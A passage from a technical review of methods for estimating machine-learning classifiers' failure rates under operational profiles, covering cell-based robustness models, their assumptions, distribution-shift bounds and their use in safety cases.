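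Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. In the threshold example, this assumption fails between 0.90 and 0.93. With more than two classes, the vote can be wrong even when the assumption holds. A classifier that is right on 15% of a cell beats random guessing among ten classes, but a wrong class may still get more votes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the classifier does very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

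### The other assumptions

The model assumes that each cell has a single true label and that the cell size this requires can be determined from the data. As with r-separation, the distance between classes in a sample tends to overstate the true distance. If the classes touch along a line across the unit square, the line passes through at least 250 of the 62,500 cells, or 0.4%, which is nearly as large as the whole estimate of 0.489%. Setting λᵢ to 1 as a precaution doesn't help at first, because step 1 makes the cells too small to contain two observed points with different labels.

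The independence assumption is doubtful because the bandwidth of 0.2 is 50 times the width of a cell. Neighbouring cells get their probabilities from almost the same data, so if one estimate is too low, those around it probably are too. Suppose that all the errors occur in 100 neighbouring cells with equal error rates, and that each cell's probability has a standard error of 10%. The standard error of their sum would be 1% if the estimates were independent but 10% if they rose and fell together, in which case the formula would understate the uncertainty by a factor of ten. Zhao and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and say they assumed it largely to keep the mathematics tractable.

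A wide bandwidth also shifts probability to the wrong places, and resampling doesn't reveal this. For data spread evenly over the unit square, Gaussian bumps with h = 0.2 put about 29% of their probability outside the square, so the cell probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Step 3 draws points uniformly within each cell. This may be harmless in a tiny cell, but real disturbances often shift inputs in a particular direction. In the threshold example, with an input of 0.54 and uniform noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, the classifier outputs the correct class 1 for 90% of the noisy copies. This falls to 80% if the sensor only reads too low, by a uniformly distributed amount of up to 0.05, and to 0% if it always reads 0.05 too low.

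Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, deal with this by taking the lowest probability of a correct output over a set of noise distributions. The average of this minimum over inputs is at most the average probability under any one distribution in the set, and at least the share of inputs that are astute. It equals that share if the set contains every distribution within the neighbourhood. They search for the worst distribution by training a mixture of normal distributions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, this gave lower estimates than the usual uniform or normal noise. The search may miss the worst distribution, so its estimate is not a guaranteed lower bound.

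Finally, the data must represent the operational profile. Training sets often contain similar numbers of each class, regardless of how often each class occurs in use. This assumption is easier to satisfy than the others, because step 2 needs only unlabelled inputs, which a system can record while it operates.

### From the unit square to images

A grid over pixel space has far too many cells to test. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (8 for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and can turn such a list back into an image. They divided the space of these lists, called the latent space, into cells, estimated how often each would occur, and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. Within each, they used multilevel splitting to measure how often random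 pixel noise caused an error. They suggest cautiously setting λᵢ to 1 in untested cells. If the tested cells held 99% of the probability, this would add one percentage point to the estimate.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the model and replace the latent cells with pixel neighbourhoods. They draw k images at random, reconstruct each from its latent list, and estimate the error rate λᵢ within an ℓ∞ ball around it. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, just under half the measured separation between classes. The final estimate is

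λ = Σ wᵢ·λᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ is the estimated probability of the ball around image i. They also tested networks with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images.

| Network | Test error | Estimate by Zhao and colleagues | Estimate by Dong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | – | 0.018% |
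| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | – | 9.7% |

For ordinary training on MNIST, the two versions' estimates differ by a factor of 77. The test set has 10,000 images, so by Hoeffding's inequality the error rate on such images is at least 0.83% with 99% confidence. This lower bound is about 18 times the later estimate.

Part of the reason may be that the later formula counts the profile twice. If the images are a random sample from the profile, as the model assumes, common kinds of image already appear more often among the k draws, and weighting them by their probability counts that frequency again. Suppose 90% of inputs come from one region, where the classifier gets 1% wrong, and 10% come from another region of the same size, where it gets 50% wrong. The true failure rate is 5.9%. Draws from the first region outnumber those from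 the second by 9 to 1, the weights raise this ratio to 81 to 1, and the estimate falls to 1.6%. A plain average over such draws would be correct. Dong and colleagues also report the plain average, as the result for a flat profile. For the MNIST network with ordinary training, it is higher than the test error.

The CIFAR-10 estimates are hard to compare with the test error because they apply to images with added noise. Random noise of up to 0.1 in every pixel value is heavy, and about as much cut accuracy to 59.3% in the test by Siedel and colleagues. An estimate of 31.5% is therefore plausible for such images, but it doesn't predict the failure rate for a camera that produces clean images.

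### Robots and patients

Dong and colleagues also applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, such as pipes and gas tanks. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate, but it also lowered average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images. On a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that adversarial training can make a system less reliable when it reduces accuracy this much.

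The last case is CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors judge how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. The estimated failure rate matched the result of plain sampling with 100,000 draws, which is evidence that the sampling and arithmetic were done correctly. But the estimate also rose with the radius of the neighbourhoods. The failure rate in use can't depend on a radius that an assessor chooses, so the estimate must partly reflect noise that the method adds.

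### When the inputs change

A bound on the error rate holds for the distribution the sample was drawn from. The simplest correction for a new profile uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new profiles assign to the same set of inputs. If the true label of each input stays the same, the error rate can rise by at most this distance. In the example at the start of this section, the distance is 0.30 and the error rate rises by 0.13.

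Separate error rates for each region give a tighter bound. In the earlier case of 20 regions with 2,500 labelled images each, we can be 99% confident that no region's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than 0.039. If the mix of regions changes, the overall error rate is then at most the average of the measured rates, weighted by the new mix, plus 0.039. This bound requires no new labels, but it holds only if the inputs within each region follow the same distribution as before.

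Stability helps with a different kind of change, where inputs move slightly but keep their labels, as when a sensor drifts. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) considers a classifier whose scores are constant within a distance r of every sample point. If the inputs move by ε on average, at most a fraction ε/r of them can move by r or more, so with 0-1 loss the error rate on the sample rises by at most ε/r. If some inputs are unstable at radius r, the bound increases by the fraction that are unstable. In the threshold example with r = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, the error rate can rise by at most 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A sensor that always read 0.005 too high would raise the error rate by only 0.005.

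*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant instead. If the average loss at an input changes by at most L per unit of distance, and ρ limits how far the inputs have to move on average to turn the old profile into the new one, then

new expected loss ≤ old expected loss + L·ρ.

A certificate for the classifier alone doesn't supply L if the true labels change abruptly, as they do at 0.90 in the threshold example.

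One could also use such a bound to generalize from a sample to the full distribution by choosing ρ large enough to cover the distance between them. *Concave Certificates* (2026) notes that with N samples in n dimensions, the necessary distance shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n). For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, this factor is 0.996, so the sample size makes almost no difference.

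### Profiles from operating records

Recent work mostly uses a few broad situations instead of thousands of tiny cells. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, assessed an object detector on driving images by weather and time of day. The detector found 65.3% of the people overall and 65.0% in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method, starting from a neutral prior, estimates the detection rate in these foggy conditions at 25%. If the 22 cases are independent, an exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the cases may not be independent, because a detector may miss several people in the same foggy image for the same reason.

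Herd and colleagues then weight each situation by how often it occurs. The overall estimate stays at 65.3%, but their measure of uncertainty is 21 times as large as when they pool all the data, because it accounts for situations with little data and for uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. They acknowledge that the number of situations multiplies with every added condition, that old results may no longer apply as performance drifts, and that the method cannot account for situations nobody has listed.

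The profile may be estimated from few records. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses workflows of several language-model agents, uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to allow for this. If mₖ of M recorded inputs belong to situation k, its probability lies between mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s), where s is a chosen weight for prior beliefs. With s = 2 and 3 cases in 100 records, the range is 2.9% to 4.9%. If the classifier failed half the time in that situation, those failures would add 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

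For general-purpose models, the profile varies between users. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user could expect 83.8% correct answers if 80% of their questions resembled the first test and 20% the second, but 62.3% if those proportions were reversed. These mixes are hypothetical, as were those in the evaluation.

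Records of failures also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car's planned action is safe. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. They fix a few prior beliefs about the monitor, such as 90% confidence that it meets its target, and compute the lowest posterior confidence consistent with those beliefs and the records.

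Suppose one failure occurs. If its type isn't recorded, a long enough run without failures restores the lost confidence. If it is recorded as a missed danger, the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs can drop to zero and stay there. Those beliefs allow for the possibility that a monitor good enough to meet the target would only ever raise false alarms, in which case one missed danger means the monitor isn't good enough. The less detailed records therefore support a more optimistic claim, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Assuming a tiny minimum probability for each type of failure, such as 10⁻¹⁵, makes recovery possible. The analysis also assumes a stable profile and independent classifications, which Salako and Muhammad call approximate at best.

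### From a failure rate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dong and colleagues start from hazards at the level of the whole system, such as an underwater vehicle coming too close to a pipeline, and use a fault tree to work out which combinations of component failures could cause them. They then use the tree to derive the classifier's maximum misclassification rate from a tolerable accident rate. They treat each assumption of the cell model as a separate claim that needs justifying for the application.

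For example, suppose an accident requires both a misclassified image, with probability 0.005, and a failure of the backup sonar, with probability 0.01. The accident probability is 0.00005 per image if the two failures are independent, but it could be as high as 0.005 if the same conditions cause both.

The tolerable accident rate is also hard to set. Dong and colleagues propose comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but note that records of their performance may be lacking. For road vehicles, Salako and Muhammad point to the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 on safety arguments for AI components. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight. Zhao considers how to use evidence about a classifier's robustness to support a claim about the system an open problem.
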